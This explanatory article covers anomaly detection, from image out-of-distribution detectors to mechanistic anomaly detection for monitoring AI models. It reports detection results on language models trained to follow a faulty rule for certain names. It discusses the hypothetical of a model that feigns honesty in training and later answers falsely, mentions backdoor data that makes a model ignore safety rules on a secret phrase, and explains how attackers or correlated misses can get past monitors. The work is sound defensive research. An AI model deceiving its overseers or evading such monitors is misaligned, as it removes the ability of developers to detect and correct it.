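Adversarial attacks are more plausible where someone benefits from getting an outlier accepted and can choose what to submit, as with uploads to a content filter. A food sorter only has to catch outliers that occur naturally, because stones and glass get in by accident and nobody alters their pixels. The same is true of most medical images, although someone could alter a scan to defraud an insurer. On the road, an attacker would have to change the scene itself, for example with a misleading sign or sticker, and the change would have to work from many angles.

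An attacker also decides how often outliers appear and can keep trying. If a detector accepts 16.9% of outliers and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is

$$1-(1-0.169)^{10}\approx 84\%$$

An attacker can try unperturbed inputs until the detector accepts one. An attacker who can compute perturbations needs fewer attempts, and even AROS accepted about two-thirds of the outliers when Mirzaei and Mathis attacked it with CIFAR-100 as the known classes. Past cases can be a reasonable guide to natural outliers, but attackers change their methods when a detector starts to catch them.

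### Looking for unusual activity inside a model

Developers could also use anomaly detection to monitor an AI model's own behavior. In 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which looks for cases where a model produces its output in an unusual way. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the idea with a diamond in a vault. (ELK, or "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of finding out what a model knows but doesn't report.)

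An AI model predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show. Usually it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. But it might predict the same picture because a thief will swap the diamond for a fake. Someone who sees only the prediction can't tell these cases apart, but the model's internal computation should differ between them.

The proposal has two steps. Researchers first find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, for why its output follows the usual pattern on a set of trusted cases D. They then check whether this explanation also covers a new case. If f measures some property of the output and x* is the new input, the question is how much of

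$$f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(x)]$$

results from the same causes that make f vary on the trusted cases. If a different cause is at work, the case is anomalous.

ARC's method differs from OOD detection because a model can process an unusual input normally, or an ordinary-looking input in an unusual way. ARC hopes the method would also catch a model that gives honest answers in training only because this serves some other aim, and later starts giving false ones. The honest and false answers would have different causes inside the model, so a monitor might detect the switch even if nobody had predicted what the false answers would look like. Developers could then shut the model down and retrain it. ARC acknowledges that this may not be enough in some high-stakes situations, for instance if a shutdown would itself be catastrophic.

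The proposal depends on finding explanations for large models' behavior. In 2022, ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation" and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large models would be impossible. Another difficulty is that unusual processing is not always harmful. Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, discussed how to relate anomalies to bad behavior in an interview with Filan (2023).

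### Tests on language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a simpler version of the idea. They treated a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, like the features of an image and looked for statistical outliers rather than explanations.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were first fine-tuned to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned a character from one group of names, such as Alice. When the name came from a second group, such as Bob, the models were trained to follow a faulty rule that sometimes still gives the right answer. The detectors were given only trusted examples, which were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then had to distinguish Alice-like from Bob-like cases on hard questions with names that weren't in the trusted examples.

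The table gives AUROCs for six kinds of question. "Average" is the mean over the detectors tested, and "best" is the highest result from any detector and layer. Entries are missing for questions on which Llama never learned to behave differently for the two groups, because there was nothing to detect.

| Questions | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
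| Addition | 86.4% | 100% | 93.2% | 100% |
| City populations | 90.9% | 98.7% | 49.4% | 58.1% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 73.6% | 95.7% | – | – |
| Hemisphere of a city | 80.4% | 95.2% | – | – |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 48.8% | 76.0% | 52.8% | 74.1% |
| Science questions | 52.4% | 64.2% | – | – |

The results for arithmetic are excellent, but the others vary widely. On city populations, the best detector was nearly perfect with Mistral and barely better than chance with Llama. The figures for the best detector are optimistic because a developer wouldn't know in advance which detector and layer to use. On sentiment questions, Llama's best AUROC was 74.1%, which under the bell-curve assumption would mean catching only about 23 of 100 anomalies at a 5% false alarm rate. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful where the stakes are low, but that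 high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

An earlier version of the test was easier because all its normal prompts mentioned Alice and all its anomalous ones mentioned Bob. A detector could succeed by noticing the name, much as one could tell ImageNet photographs from enlarged CIFAR images by their sharpness. The *mad research update* from EleutherAI, the research group where Johnston and Belrose work, reports that a simple detector averaged 95% on that version. Adding more names made detection harder on some of the datasets.

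### How do these monitors cope with distribution shift?

A monitor should ignore the shift from easy to hard questions. EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on the population questions and found that normal and anomalous cases differed mainly along one direction, while easy and hard questions differed along another. A detector could in principle respond only to the first direction, but the Mahalanobis distance measures differences along both, so a hard question can raise the distance even when the model's behavior is normal.

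AUROC does not reflect this problem because it compares normal hard questions with anomalous hard questions. In deployment, developers would set the threshold using trusted easy questions. If hard questions generally get more unusual scores, a threshold that flags 5% of the easy questions will flag far more than 5% of the normal hard ones, just as it might for scans from a new machine.

The science questions had a more extreme shift. The correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy ones and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. Johnston and colleagues kept this accidental imbalance as a test. The imbalance may explain the poor results, although the population questions were equally imbalanced and detection still worked well on them with Mistral.

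Training a probe on labeled examples didn't solve the problem either. Johnston and colleagues trained one to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, then used its score to find Bob-like answers. With Mistral, its AUROC averaged 64.2%, well below the Mahalanobis distance's 81.6%. It was 84.2% on the hemisphere questions but only 40.8% on addition, where the probe usually rated the other answers as more suspicious than the Bob-like ones. What the probe learned about false statements apparently didn't transfer to every kind of faulty reasoning.

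### How far does the comparison with images hold?

Close lookalikes are a problem in both fields. For the language models, Johnston and colleagues measured how far apart the activations of the two groups lie, relative to their overall spread:

$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Here μ is the average activation vector of each group and Σ is the covariance of both groups together. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The hardest harmful cases to detect would be those in which the model works almost as it usually does.

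The base-rate calculation also applies directly to monitors, where the share of true outliers is probably smaller than 100 in a million if serious misbehavior is rare. Reviewing the most suspicious cases first can help. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a monitoring system that selects unusual actions by AI models for human review without deciding whether they are harmful. It measures success by how many actions a person has to examine before finding a confirmed problem. In the bell-curve example with outliers as hard as NINCO's, someone who reviewed the images flagged at the 95% threshold in random order would see almost 600, on average, before the first outlier. Starting with the 113 most suspicious images would reduce that to about eight.

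An attacker could in principle also fool a safety monitor by optimizing an input against its score. This is harder with text than with images, because words can't change by tiny amounts. EleutherAI tested activation-based detectors on perturbed images. The Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of about 80% on a standard image classifier, but did no better than chance on a classifier trained to resist perturbations. The perturbations targeted only the classifier, and EleutherAI didn't test attacks on the detectors.

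The comparison between image classifiers and language models is weaker on what counts as anomalous. People can usually check an image against the classifier's list of classes, but there is no comparable list of a language model's normal behaviors. Researchers also use "anomalous" in different ways. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses it for training data that causes unexpected behavior, such as examples that teach a model to ignore its safety rules when it sees a secret phrase. A method that finds such phrases might not help detect when a model reasons badly about an unfamiliar question.

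Developers of a language model can also intervene in its internal activity and estimate how the answer would change, an option the image benchmarks don't test. Johnston and colleagues used such estimates as input for some detectors, but EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that these detectors didn't consistently beat ones that use only activations.

Developers can also collect a large batch of unlabeled cases and look for directions in which it varies more than the trusted examples do. This raised the average AUROC on Mistral to 93.6%, but the test batches contained many anomalies, all caused by the same kind of change to the prompt. If only 100 cases in a million were anomalous, they would hardly affect the batch's overall variation, especially if they differed from one another. The 93.6% is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would find a rare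 failure.

A detector that works well on images may not work well on a language model's activations. In preliminary tests, Johnston and colleagues tried a version of the relative Mahalanobis distance on language models and dropped it because it did much worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance.

### Detectors as one layer among several

A weak detector can still be useful if other safeguards compensate for its errors. For example, a fast detector can screen every input, and a slower, more accurate check can then examine whatever it flags. In the example with a million images, suppose the second check dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones. About 500 false alarms remain, along with 79 of the 83 flagged outliers, so roughly one alarm in seven is real instead of one in 600. The second check can't recover the 17 outliers that the detector missed, because it runs only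 on flagged images.

Running two detectors on every input can reduce the number of misses. If each detector misses a share m of the outliers and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

If two detectors each miss 16.9% of the outliers and their misses are independent, 2.9% of the outliers would get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 9.9% would get past both. With a correlation of 1, the second detector adds nothing because it misses the same outliers as the first.

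The second detector also raises false alarms. To keep the total at about 5%, each detector could flag only 2.5% of normal inputs. Under the bell-curve assumption, each would then miss 26% of the outliers. If the misses were independent, the pair would miss 6.8%, a large improvement over a single detector. If the misses had a correlation of 0.5, the pair would miss 16.4%, almost the same as one detector alone. How much a second detector helps therefore depends on how often the two miss the same outliers.

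Different detectors are likely to fail together. On the NINCO benchmark, ten of the eleven detectors that Bitterwolf and colleagues tried on the same network accepted nearly all the fur seal images as in-distribution. Detectors that use the same features lack the same information, and a change such as a new scanner can affect all of them. An attacker who knows about several detectors can also optimize against their combined score, as Fort did with two networks.

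In tests on language models, Johnston and colleagues compared detectors across datasets and layers. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of another activation-based detector, but only 0.60 with that of a detector that used the estimated effects of interventions. In some cases where activation-based detectors did no better than chance, detectors based on intervention effects did modestly better. This gives some support for combining different kinds of signal, but simply joining the two kinds of feature didn't improve the average result.

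These correlations show that the same datasets tend to be easy or hard for the detectors, but not whether the detectors miss the same individual cases. Two detectors could each score 80% on a dataset and still make different mistakes. To find out how much a second layer adds, researchers would have to measure the share of outliers that both detectors miss at a fixed total number of false alarms.

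Safeguards that don't rely on the same images or activations as the anomaly detector are less likely to miss the same outliers. For example, a food-sorting line could add a metal detector. A hospital could also have a doctor read every scan, whatever its anomaly score. Limiting what a system can do without approval also reduces the harm from undetected outliers.
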